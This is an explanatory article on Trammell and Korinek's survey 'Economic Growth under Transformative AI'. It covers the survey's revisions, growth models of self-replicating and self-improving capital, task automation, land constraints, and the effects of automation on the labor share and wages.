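# Trammell and Korinek's survey "Economic Growth under Transformative AI"

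## What the survey is and the growth theory it uses

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* is a survey article by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. They rewrite the main economic models of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in a common notation and compare what they imply for growth and for workers. The survey began as a working paper in 2020 and appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

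Trammell and Korinek start from two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957. Over long periods, output per person in industrial countries has grown at a roughly constant rate, and workers have received a roughly constant fraction of output as wages, a fraction called the labor share. Trammell and Korinek call these the Kaldor facts. They ask under what conditions AI would end the steady growth, and what would then happen to the labor share and wages.

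AI could do this in two ways. It could automate production, so that machines make goods, including more machines, with little human work. It could also automate research and development, so that machines discover the technologies that make machines better. In the survey's shorthand, capital comes to "self-replicate" in the first case and to "self-improve" in the second.

Trammell was a graduate student in economics at Oxford when the paper first circulated, according to the podcast page *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Hear This Idea, 2021). He later moved to Stanford. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that he switched from studying financial crises to studying AI in 2015 and now leads research at Anthropic.

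### Four versions and a changing message

The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, issued the first version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* as its Working Paper 8-2020. The copy at the Centre for the Governance of AI has an October 2020 cover but a text dated February 2023, so parts of the "2020 version" were written after 2020. Trammell and Korinek (2020) wrote partly for technical readers from outside economics and subtitled the paper a guide to "the vast range of possibilities". The original abstract, still on the Centre's page for the paper, states the aim of surveying the models and explaining why their predictions differ so starkly, without trying to predict the future.

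That range included outcomes in which AI lowers the growth rate, even below zero, raises it once and for all, or makes growth accelerate without limit. AI could lower growth by reducing saving, and with it investment, or by making inventions so easy to copy that firms lose the incentive to invent.

The second version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* came out in October 2023 as National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) Working Paper 31815. It dropped the subtitle and moved the explanation of elasticity to an appendix. In the new abstract, Trammell and Korinek (2023) described faster growth and a lower labor share from self-replicating capital, and still faster growth from self-improving capital. They judged that sufficiently advanced AI was "likely to deliver both effects". The evidence barely changed, and the summary table listed the same 25 scenarios as in 2020, including the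 two in which AI harms growth.

The September 2025 revision is much shorter and largely rewritten. Trammell and Korinek now call several findings "robust", above all that full automation of production would by itself raise growth dramatically and lower the labor share. Their table has shrunk to 12 scenarios, none of which shows AI lowering long-run growth. The closest is marked ambiguous and covers models in which faster innovation reduces the profits that reward innovators. They are more cautious about automating research than they were in 2023, saying that it would speed up the transformation but might not bring it about alone. They leave the effect on wages open. The fourth version is the journal article, in volume 18 of the *Annual Review*, pages 589–611.

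The survey's message became firmer partly because Trammell and Korinek added an argument that, on usual assumptions, saving could not fall fast enough to cancel the acceleration in growth. But much of the change comes from narrowing the question. The 2020 version covered AI of every degree, including tools that merely help researchers, while the 2025 abstract focuses on the effects of systems "that can automate essentially all work". The definition of transformative AI also became stricter. In 2023, AI counted as transformative if it broke either Kaldor fact. In 2025, it must make capital a close enough substitute for labor "to drive growth on its own", which puts much of the conclusion about growth into the definition. "Robust" therefore means that the result holds across many models once such AI exists, and does not address whether it will exist.

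### Output and who receives it

All the models rest on a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output:

Y = F(K, L)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labor. More of either input raises output, though each extra unit adds less than the one before if the other input stays the same. The function has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. Trammell and Korinek justify this by imagining a second Earth with the same workers and capital, which would presumably produce as much as the first.

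The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more unit of labor. In a competitive market the wage equals it, because rivals would hire away workers who were paid less than they add, and firms would gain by laying off workers who were paid more. By the same reasoning, the rental price of capital equals the marginal product of capital. With constant returns to scale, payments to labor and capital add up exactly to total output, by Euler's theorem. The labor share is the wage times the number of workers, divided by output.

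The reasoning assumes that everyone has a job. Many people would stop working if wages fell far enough, so Trammell and Korinek suggest interpreting a wage collapse in a model as mass unemployment.

### How easily machines replace workers

The effect of capital accumulation on the labor share depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε. This is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. For example, ε is 0.5 if firms raise the ratio by half a percent and 2 if they raise it by 2%.

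When the elasticity of substitution, ε, is below one, the price of an increasingly abundant input falls faster than its quantity rises, so its owners receive a smaller share of income. Trammell and Korinek use food as the example in their appendix. Other goods replace food poorly, so people spent a larger share of their income on it when it was scarce. Factory goods, by contrast, replace handmade goods well, and spending shifted towards them as they became plentiful. Left and right shoes are the extreme case of ε = 0, because more of one is useless without more of the other.

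Economists call inputs with an elasticity below one gross complements and inputs with an elasticity above one gross substitutes. The survey mostly uses a rescaled version of the same number, the substitution parameter ρ = (ε − 1)/ε. An elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1, an elasticity of 2 gives ρ = 0.5, and perfect substitutes have ρ = 1. If the elasticity stays the same whatever the quantities, the production function takes the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

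Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The letter A stands for capital-augmenting technology, which acts like having more machines, and B for labor-augmenting technology, which acts like having more workers. At ρ = 0 the formula breaks down and the Cobb-Douglas function takes its place:

Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a)

In a Cobb-Douglas economy, capital receives a fixed fraction a of income and labor receives the rest. If a = 1/3, there is one worker and technology doesn't change, then raising capital from 8 units to 64 raises output from 2 to 4 and the wage from 1⅓ to 2⅔, so labor's share stays at two thirds.

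The next table compares four economies that start with equal amounts of effective capital and labor and split income evenly between the two. Capital then grows while labor and technology stay the same.

| Elasticity ε | ρ | Output, capital × 10 | Output, capital × 100 | Labor share, capital × 10 | Labor share, capital × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | × 1.8 | × 1.98 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | × 3.2 | × 10 | 50% | 50% |
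| 2 | 0.5 | × 4.3 | × 30 | 24% | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | × 5.5 | × 50.5 | 9% | 1% |

In the top row, even a hundredfold increase in capital fails to double output, because output cannot exceed BL, the effective supply of labor, however many machines there are. With an elasticity of 2, output has no such ceiling, and almost all the income goes to the owners of capital.

### Why industrial growth has been steady

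Real economies look more like the top two rows. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2022 review by Gechert and colleagues of the estimates for the view that the elasticity between capital and labor is currently no higher than one. In that case, accumulating machines cannot sustain growth indefinitely. Better machines cannot either, because a rise in A only multiplies K and so is subject to the same limit.

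A rise in B raises the ceiling. The economist Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that steady growth in this framework requires labor-augmenting technology. If B grows by 2% a year, roughly the historical pace in rich countries, while the number of workers and the fraction of output going into new capital stay constant, the capital stock also settles into 2% growth, provided saving is high enough. Effective capital and effective labor then grow at the same rate, so constant returns make output grow by 2% too. The ratio between the two inputs stays constant, as do their shares of income, so the same mechanism produces both Kaldor facts.

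With saving rate s, growth rate g and no depreciation, the capital share settles at (sA/g)^ρ. If ρ = −1, g = 2% and sA = 6%, the capital share is one third, which is about the historical figure.

Inventors also have a reason to favor labor-augmenting technology. Capital accumulates as output grows but labor does not, so labor becomes the scarcer input, and augmenting the scarcer input is usually most profitable. Uzawa's argument takes the growth of B as given, while other models explain it as the result of researchers' work.

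Had capital and labor been gross substitutes, capital could have driven growth alone, but the labor share would have fallen towards zero. This broadly conflicts with the historical record. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that the labor share has declined in recent decades, especially in heavily automated industries, though the data do not yet show a break in growth.

Steady growth is also fairly specific to certain places and periods. Kaldor used British and American data from the mid-19th to the mid-20th century, and later economists found the same pattern in other industrial countries. But Trammell and Korinek also plot growth for the whole world since 1500, and that rate rises as one country after another industrializes. They warn against predicting future growth from either pattern, and conclude only that growth has changed pace before.

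### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate is constant, double-exponential when the rate itself rises by a constant percentage each year, and hyperbolic when the rate rises so fast that output would become infinite at a definite date. The three economies in this table start with output of 100, growing at 2% a year. The rate stays at 2% in the first economy, grows by 2% a year in the second, and rises in proportion to output in the third.

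| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 165 | 191 | 200 |
| 40 | 223 | 341 | 500 |
| 49 | 266 | 528 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 272 | 557 | infinite |
| 100 | 739 | about 59,500 | – |

After 25 years, the second and third paths are still within 5% of each other. A statistician would struggle to tell which one the economy was on, even though one of them ends 25 years later.

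Self-replicating machines can illustrate double-exponential growth. Suppose each machine can build one more machine in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. The stock of machines doubles, then triples, then grows fivefold. To illustrate hyperbolic growth, Trammell and Korinek describe a technology that speeds up its own improvement. Its level doubles over one period, then again in half a period, then in a quarter. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … equals 2, infinitely many doublings fit into two periods.

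In the first two versions of the survey, Trammell and Korinek use "Type I growth explosion" for any case in which the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date, and "Type II explosion" for the hyperbolic case. The labels come from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

Trammell and Korinek state that basic physics rules out both infinite output and exponential growth that lasts forever. But they take seriously the possibility that an economy could follow one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or some other limit that hardly matters today begins to constrain growth.

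### What the survey leaves out

Trammell and Korinek do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. In 2023 they referred readers who wanted a probability to Erdil and Besiroglu. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance that the growth rate will rise at least tenfold if AI that can match skilled humans at all cognitive tasks arrives this century.

Trammell and Korinek give no dates of their own, and study where economies end up more than how they get there. As a reason for caution, the 2020 version opens with the 1960 prediction by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, that machines would soon replace all human labor. The 2025 revision has a bolder conclusion, that such changes could come "within decades or even years". This judgement relies on forecasts of AI capabilities and cannot be derived from the paper's growth models.

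The survey also leaves out most inequality among workers. The models generally treat labor as uniform and track the average wage. In 2020, Trammell and Korinek defended this by arguing that AI will probably outdo everyone in the long run, so differences in human talent would stop mattering, though they granted that they might be wrong. The 2025 revision has a short passage on skills that workers cannot acquire, but no full account of who gains and who loses.

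The survey's largest omission is catastrophic risk. Standard growth models contain no mechanism by which more productive capital could endanger anyone, and the survey does not add one. Each version mentions existential risk only in its conclusion. In the 2020 version, Trammell and Korinek linked this risk to whether production needs human work. As long as it does, people could in principle impoverish "any robot overlords by going on strike". They saw more reason to worry in models where capital grows, does research and improves itself with no human input.

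## Automating production: output growth and the labor share

The simplest model of fully automated production treats machines and workers as perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

Trammell and Korinek interpret A here as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people turn a fraction s of output Y into new machines, while technology and the number of workers stay the same, they add sY machines each year. Each machine adds A to output, so output rises by sAY. Its growth rate is sA, minus the rate at which machines wear out. Economists call this an AK economy.

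If s is 25% and A is 0.4, output grows by 10% a year. Workers still produce BL, the same amount as before. If BL was 65% of output at the start, it is about half a percent after 50 years, because output has grown 117-fold. The labor share falls towards zero even though workers' total pay doesn't change.

Growth accelerates if machines keep improving. If A rises by 2% a year, the growth rate of the machine stock also rises by 2% a year, from 10% to about 27% after five decades. This is double-exponential growth. Firms would also have more reason to improve machines, because a shortage of labor would no longer hold output back.

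Perfect substitution isn't necessary for these results. Once the elasticity is permanently above one, the long-run growth rate changes from the smaller of sA and the growth rate of effective labor to the larger. In the earlier example of steady growth, sA was 6% and effective labor grew by 2%, so a switch to gross substitutes would triple growth even if machines never improved. If sA were below 2%, the switch would add nothing.

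### Saving, and machines that build machines

The survey argues that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. The interest rate equals A, so when A grows exponentially, the accumulated return on a dollar invested today grows double-exponentially. An investor with a constant willingness to trade consumption now for consumption later will choose a consumption path that also grows double-exponentially, and must save enough to fund it. The argument does not apply to an investor who becomes less and less willing to make that trade as consumption rises.

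This argument does not cover an economy in which each generation spends everything before it dies. The 2020 version of the survey includes such a model, by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff. Young people save half their wages, and old people consume all their wealth. When robots become four times as productive, wages halve, so investment also halves and later output falls. But Trammell and Korinek point out that people who live mainly from capital currently save more than people who live mainly from wages. A shift of income towards capital would therefore speed up growth.

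Growth in an AK economy also requires machines that can make more machines. The economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray worked out a condition for this in 2017. In their model, a robot does the work of one person in making ordinary goods but less than that in making robots. Suppose one extra worker in a well-equipped robot factory produces three robots, and a robot does half as much work there as a person. An extra robot then produces 1.5 robots, and growth can sustain itself. If a robot did only a quarter as much work as a person, an extra one would produce 0.75 robots, too few to replace itself. People would remain the scarce input in robot factories, output would reach a ceiling, and the labor share would rise towards one.

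Mookherjee and Ray also pointed out that labor can keep its share despite rapid growth if machines build machines without human help but consumption goods come from a Cobb-Douglas function of capital and labor. If capital's exponent is one third and the machine stock grows by 12% a year, consumption grows by 4% a year, and workers always receive two thirds of the revenue from consumption goods. This resembles the trend of recent decades, in which manufacturing has used more and more capital while services have continued to need people. But the result requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one in producing consumption goods. The labor share falls to zero if the elasticity is any higher, and consumption can grow only as fast as effective labor if it is any lower. Trammell and Korinek therefore set the case aside as a technical possibility.

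### Automating one task at a time

In practice, machines have taken over work piece by piece. The economist Joseph Zeira modeled this in 1998, and Aghion, Jones and Jones extended the model. Output requires a range of tasks, which are gross complements, so a shortage in one holds back the whole. Machines or workers can do a fraction b of the tasks, and only workers can do the rest. When capital is plentiful, machines do every task they can. Each automated task then gets K/b units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) units of labor:

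Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At ρ = −1, an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to:

Y = 1 / [b²/K + (1 − b)²/L]

One can think of the tasks as successive stages of work, with the square brackets giving the time per unit of output. With unlimited capital, the automated stages take no time, but the manual ones still take (1 − b)²/L, so output cannot exceed L/(1 − b)². The factor 1 − b is squared because automation both reduces the number of manual stages and increases the number of workers at each.

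The table shows output for an economy with one worker.

| Fraction of tasks machines can do, b | Output ceiling | Output with 100 machines | Output with 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 101 | 5,050 |
| 1 | none | 101 | 10,001 |

The additional 9,900 machines add almost nothing to output when half the tasks are automated. With 100 machines, automating the last 1% of tasks adds nothing, because machines have become the scarce input.

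In this model, automation acts as labor-augmenting technology. At ρ = −1, the formula is a standard CES function with A = 1/b² and B = 1/(1 − b)². As b rises, B rises and A falls, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks while machines spread over more. If machines take over 1% of the remaining manual tasks each year, B grows by about 2% a year and the labor share settles at a constant level, which again matches the Kaldor facts. Trammell and Korinek mention the possibility that this process produced the growth of the past few centuries.

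US data fit this account. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculated both technology terms for American private business from 1950 to 2023. The labor-augmenting term rose by 2.3% a year, while the capital-augmenting term fell by 1.0% a year. The task model predicts such a fall when automation spreads quickly. The fall would be strange if the capital-augmenting term measured only the quality of machines.

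When b reaches one, the function becomes Y = K + L and the AK results apply. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh showed in 2024 that growth can change in the same way before then, if automation advances faster than capital accumulates. Suppose machines can do 99% of tasks but there are only 50 machines per worker. Workers then still do some tasks that machines could do, and an extra machine replaces a worker in one of those tasks. Output per worker is 51, as it would be with full automation. If automation stopped at 99%, capital would eventually catch up and the ceiling would matter again. In 2020, Trammell and Korinek thought that, given how much people save, automation would have to speed up dramatically to stay ahead of capital.

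New tasks might keep b below one indefinitely. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, old tasks are replaced by new ones at which workers are more productive. If people invent tasks as fast as they automate them, the labor share stays constant. Incentives push toward this balance, because further automation technology has no immediate value once machines could do more tasks than the available capital can cover, and it becomes valuable again when manual tasks are abundant.

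Trammell and Korinek agree that new work has partly offset automation, and they warn that extrapolating from lists of today's tasks may make full automation look closer than it is. But they argue that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and that machines with all of these abilities could do any new task as soon as someone invents it.

### Land and other fixed resources

More machines do not create more land. To include it, Trammell and Korinek multiply an input made from capital and labor by a fixed resource, W, in a Cobb-Douglas function:

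Y = A · F(K, L)^m · W^(1 − m)

A is now general technology, which raises the productivity of everything at once, and 1 − m is the resource's share of income. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so with a constant workforce:

output growth = technology growth / (1 − capital share)

The division reflects a feedback loop. Better technology raises output, some of the output becomes capital, and the capital raises output again. With a capital share of one third, technology growth of 1.33% a year produces output growth of 2%. If automation then lets capital take over labor's share as well, leaving 5% for land, the same technology growth produces output growth of about 27%. Unlike in the AK economy with improving machines, the growth rate does not rise without limit, but the labor share still falls to zero.

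This long-run growth rate is sensitive to the resource share, and would be under 7% if land received 20% of income. The economy may also approach it very slowly. If capital grew by 6% a year at the moment of full automation, with a constant saving rate and no depreciation, output growth would be about 7% at first and only about 15% a century later. Faster technology growth can make output grow much faster. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, which also includes land, the cost of effective capital halves every two years, and growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once robots are cheap enough to use.

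A resource that is a gross complement limits growth more severely. As machines multiply, the resource's owners receive a growing share of income, eventually almost all of it, and output stops growing unless people learn to use the resource more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, a share that isn't noticeably rising, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. But a small share is weak evidence about the distant future, since even an essential input is cheap while it is plentiful. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are well below one over short periods and higher over long ones.

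### Whether capital is replacing labor yet

The economist William Nordhaus tested in 2021 whether the economy was approaching such an acceleration. If machines were becoming gross substitutes for labor, growth and the capital share should both be rising. Growth could also accelerate through demand, if people became willing to replace other goods with ever cheaper computing, and computing should then take a growing share of spending. Nordhaus concluded that the evidence was mostly against both kinds of acceleration. Trammell and Korinek report that one of them extended the analysis to 2025 with the same result, and found little sign of self-replicating capital in the supply chains for robots and computers.

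Direct estimates also put the elasticity below one. Jones and Tonetti report that the 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, which corrects for publication bias, supports a mean of 0.3. Two other studies, from 2021 and 2025, give values between about 0.4 and 0.7. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued that capital and labor are already gross substitutes, but this is a minority view.

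The US labor share is harder to interpret. In private business, it fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023, the last year in Jones and Tonetti's data. This large fall doesn't require an elasticity of substitution above one. In the task model, automating more tasks lowers the labor share while better machines raise it, so the share can move either way. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor don't explain, shows no comparable break. It grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023.

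Computers provide a clearer test. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income going to computers in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as expected if computers are gross complements to other inputs.

All of this evidence concerns machines that can do only some tasks. In the task model, as long as capital is plentiful, the elasticity stays at 0.5 whether machines can do half the tasks or 98% of them. It becomes infinite when they can do them all. The estimates therefore show that full automation hasn't arrived, but not how far away it is.

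### Small gains and weak links

Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, productivity would rise by at most 1% under the first estimate and about 7% under the second. Both estimates mainly cover the production of goods and services and leave out most of what AI might do for research.

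Even the higher estimate is far from explosive growth, but neither estimate contradicts the AK result, which assumes machines can do everything. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled three paths to 2030. On the most modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti raise an objection that applies to much more powerful AI. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit output. They calculate that if AI did all the work of today's software infinitely well, GDP would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, because software is only about 2% of GDP. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. This calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed.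 If displaced office workers moved into those tasks, as workers do in the task model above, the gain would be larger.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, in which machines gradually take over both production and research. In one simulation, machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, every industry progresses like the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If such tasks exist, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

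The historical simulation depends on data from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. Its answers imply that machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and that machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The paper is preliminary, and the numbers have changed between versions.

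*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) objects that new ideas in this model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", a kind of labor that grows with investment and could relieve the shortage of people, but acknowledges that building a better model would be much harder.

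Another reply, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts the model but disputes the dates. It argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once the weak links no longer need human labor. The blogger expects robots to match typical workers in general physical work around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, with energy as a likely new limit. The slower simulation implies that such robots will arrive only in the 2040s or later. The earlier date relies on extrapolating AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones, where there is less evidence.

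The two sides agree on more than their growth forecasts suggest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that faster growth requires machines to take over "the vast majority of the weak links", and in his simulations with Tonetti, growth explodes once machines can do every task. The objection therefore doesn't undermine Trammell and Korinek's claim about full automation, but it is a reason to doubt that AI able to do most tasks, but not all, would produce a proportionate share of that growth.

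## Automating production: wages

The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labor share. When machines become good substitutes for people, output per worker soars and the labor share heads for zero, so the effect on wages depends on which changes faster. In a constant-elasticity economy:

labor share = (BL/Y)^ρ

wage = B^ρ (Y/L)^(1−ρ)

Suppose ρ = 0.5 and the number of workers and their technology B stay the same. If machines raise output a hundredfold, the wage rises tenfold, while the labor share falls to a tenth of its earlier level, for example from 60% to 6%. Workers gain less when machines are closer substitutes for them. At ρ = 0.9, the same growth in output raises wages by only 58%. At ρ = 1, the wage equals B, so it doesn't change.

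In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek prove more generally that if capital and labor are the only inputs and returns to scale are constant, more capital cannot lower the average wage. An extra machine adds to output exactly what its owner receives in rent, but it also slightly lowers the rent on existing machines. Since payments to capital and labor add up to total output, whatever the owners of existing machines lose must go to workers. The same holds for technology that improves all capital equally.

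Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, wages return to their old level once investors have equipped the larger workforce. If the two groups' skills differ, natives gain on average from trading with immigrants, but those in the occupations where immigrants are relatively most skilled may lose.

### Robots that draw capital away from workers

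Average wages can fall if technology improves robots but not the equipment that people work with. Suppose robots produce goods alone in one sector, while people and equipment produce the same goods in another. A fraction z of capital serves as equipment:

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α (BL)^(1−α)

Investors shift capital between the sectors until it earns the same return in both. A robot earns A, so equipment must also earn A, which gives:

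equipment per effective worker = zK/(BL) = (α/A)^(1/(1−α))

wage = (1 − α) B (α/A)^(α/(1−α))

The 2025 revision inverts the fraction α/A in deriving the equipment share, but its conclusion about wages is correct. If α is one third and robots become four times as efficient, equipment per worker falls to an eighth of its previous level. Each worker then produces and earns half as much, even though total output rises.

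Trammell and Korinek call such technology labor-depleting. With α at one third, wages rise only if B grows more than half as fast as A. If B keeps growing at its historical 2% a year, wages fall whenever robots improve by more than 4% a year. Wages can fall because the robots improve faster than the equipment. If both improved at the same rate, wages would depend only on B, as under perfect substitution.

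### Land and scarce skills

Wages can also fall if production needs something that machines cannot make more of, such as land. Let m be the share of income that goes to capital and labor together, with the rest going to landowners. If only capital improves, the wage is proportional to Y^(1−ρ/m), so it rises with output only if m is greater than ρ. The table shows how wages change when output rises a hundredfold.

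| Resource share of income | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 10 | × 1.6 | × 1 |
| 5% | × 8.9 | × 1.3 | × 0.78 |
| 20% | × 5.6 | × 0.56 | × 0.32 |

As more machines share the same land, each one earns less, and part of what their owners lose now goes to landowners instead of workers. Under perfect substitution, a worker can be replaced by a fixed number of machines, so the wage falls with the return on a machine. At today's resource share of about 5%, the wage falls by roughly a fifth. Technology that raises the productivity of everything at once would prevent this fall, but the wage would still stagnate in the long run.

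The same formula applies if the scarce input is a skill that most people cannot acquire. Ordinary workers then take the place of labor in the model, and skilled workers take the place of landowners. David Hémous and Morten Olsen use a similar model to attribute rising wage inequality to automation. But Trammell and Korinek point out that automation can just as easily reduce inequality, depending on whose work machines replace. In studies they cite, AI has narrowed productivity differences in coding, customer service and writing, and widened them in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

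### When lower wages reduce saving

In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, a fourfold improvement in robots halves both wages and saving, leaving almost everyone poorer. Wages fall because better robots draw capital away from equipment, as in the two-sector economy. Retirees have half as much saved but earn twice the return, so their investment income is unchanged, but they have only half as much capital to sell and spend. Only people who are already old when the robots improve are better off, because they saved out of the earlier, higher wages.

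If robots keep improving, young people's consumption falls towards zero, while retirees' consumption settles at a low but positive level. The government could prevent the loss by subsidizing investment or by taxing the old to support the young.

Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna object that owners of capital save more than wage earners. This undermines the model's forecast for output more than its forecast for wages, because the wage in the model depends only on how productive robots are.

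### How rising wages make robots profitable

Full automation does not require a sudden breakthrough. In another of the survey's models, robots can do everything people can, but at first they cost too much. One unit of capital buys θ robots, each able to do one person's work, so a robot costs 1/θ. Workers receive a share 1 − α of income and equipment receives α. Investors start to build robots when a unit of capital would earn more as robots, θ(1 − α)Y/L, than as equipment, αY/K. This happens when:

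K/L > α / (θ(1 − α))

If α is one third, equipment per worker must exceed half the price of a robot. Suppose a robot costs $1 million and the average worker has $200,000 of equipment. If equipment per worker grows by 2% a year, it passes $500,000 after about 46 years, even if robots never improve. If a robot costs half as much, the threshold is $250,000, and equipment per worker reaches it after about 11 years.

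After that, further investment no longer raises wages, because capital and labor are interchangeable at the margin. Wages still rise with improvements in general technology, but better robots lower them. With α at one third, wages fall if robots improve more than three times as fast as technology in general.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth with a collapsing labor share will probably arrive eventually, regardless of what current data show. Their argument assumes that machines able to do all work are possible at some fixed cost, and that wages keep rising until that cost is worth paying.

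In Hanson's model, machines keep improving and production needs land. Growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% when the economy crosses the same kind of threshold. Wages rise while all capital serves as equipment, but once robots become worth building, labor stops being scarce. In the simplified version that Trammell and Korinek present in 2020, people and robots together still receive a constant fraction of output, but the amount of work they do grows faster than output because the need for land limits output growth. The wage therefore falls towards zero, eventually halving every two years, as does the cost of effective capital. If technology improved equipment but not robots, the wage would stagnate.

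### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh also studied wages during the transition, using a version of the task model fitted to macroeconomic data. They found that wages rise and then fall, settling at a low level once machines can do everything. The simple task model with one worker, 10,000 machines and an elasticity of 0.5 shows why.

| Fraction of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
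|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 99 | 98 |
| 99% | 5,050 | 2,550 |
| 99.9% | 9,921 | 98 |
| 100% | 10,001 | 1 |

At first, automation lets people concentrate on the few tasks that hold back output, so their work becomes extremely valuable. Once more than about 99% of tasks are automated, so little work remains for people that it no longer holds output back. The wage ends up equal to what a single machine earns.

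Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages robust, because automation currently acts as labor-augmenting technology. They are more cautious about the later fall, because we cannot tell from current data how many machines a person will be worth once the two are interchangeable. When ρ = −1, replacing (BL)^ρ in the production function with c(cBL)^ρ, for any positive c, changes nothing observable today. But when ρ reaches one and people and machines become interchangeable, the wage is c²B instead of B. If c is 3, workers earn nine times what the original calibration implies after full automation, and if c is one third, they earn a ninth.

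### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues examine the next few years in scenarios from September 2026. They divide American workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales, professional and office work, and those in all other occupations, such as construction. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of workers and are the only ones that AI affects directly. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. By 2030, AI does 4%, 12% or 30% of the economy's tasks, depending on the scenario. Displaced workers have to search for new jobs, and cognitive wages adjust slowly.

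The table shows the results for the start of 2030. Wages are relative to an economy without AI, in which GDP grows by 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
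| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but total labor income is only 0.5% higher, because labor's share of income is a quarter lower. Almost all the gain goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to its level without AI.

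The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and the wage results depend heavily on how fast investors can add capital. The baseline assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. If it grows by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9% lower than without AI. If investors supply unlimited capital at an unchanged return, the average wage is 30% higher than without AI. Faster investment helps workers here because scarce machines would otherwise earn high rents, which would absorb the gains from automation.

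How quickly wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs. With fully flexible wages, their pay in the extreme scenario is 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% are unemployed. With very rigid wages, 24% are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs earn 3% more than without AI. The large gains in other occupations depend on the assumption that robots do not advance rapidly into physical work, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030.

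### What human work is worth after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, or "compute". People still earn wages because their work saves compute that has other uses. If the compute needed to replicate an hour of a nurse's work could otherwise produce $50 worth of goods, the nurse can earn at most $50 an hour. As compute grows, output grows in proportion, but this limit stays the same. The labor share therefore falls to zero, although Restrepo finds that the average wage ends up higher than before such AI existed.

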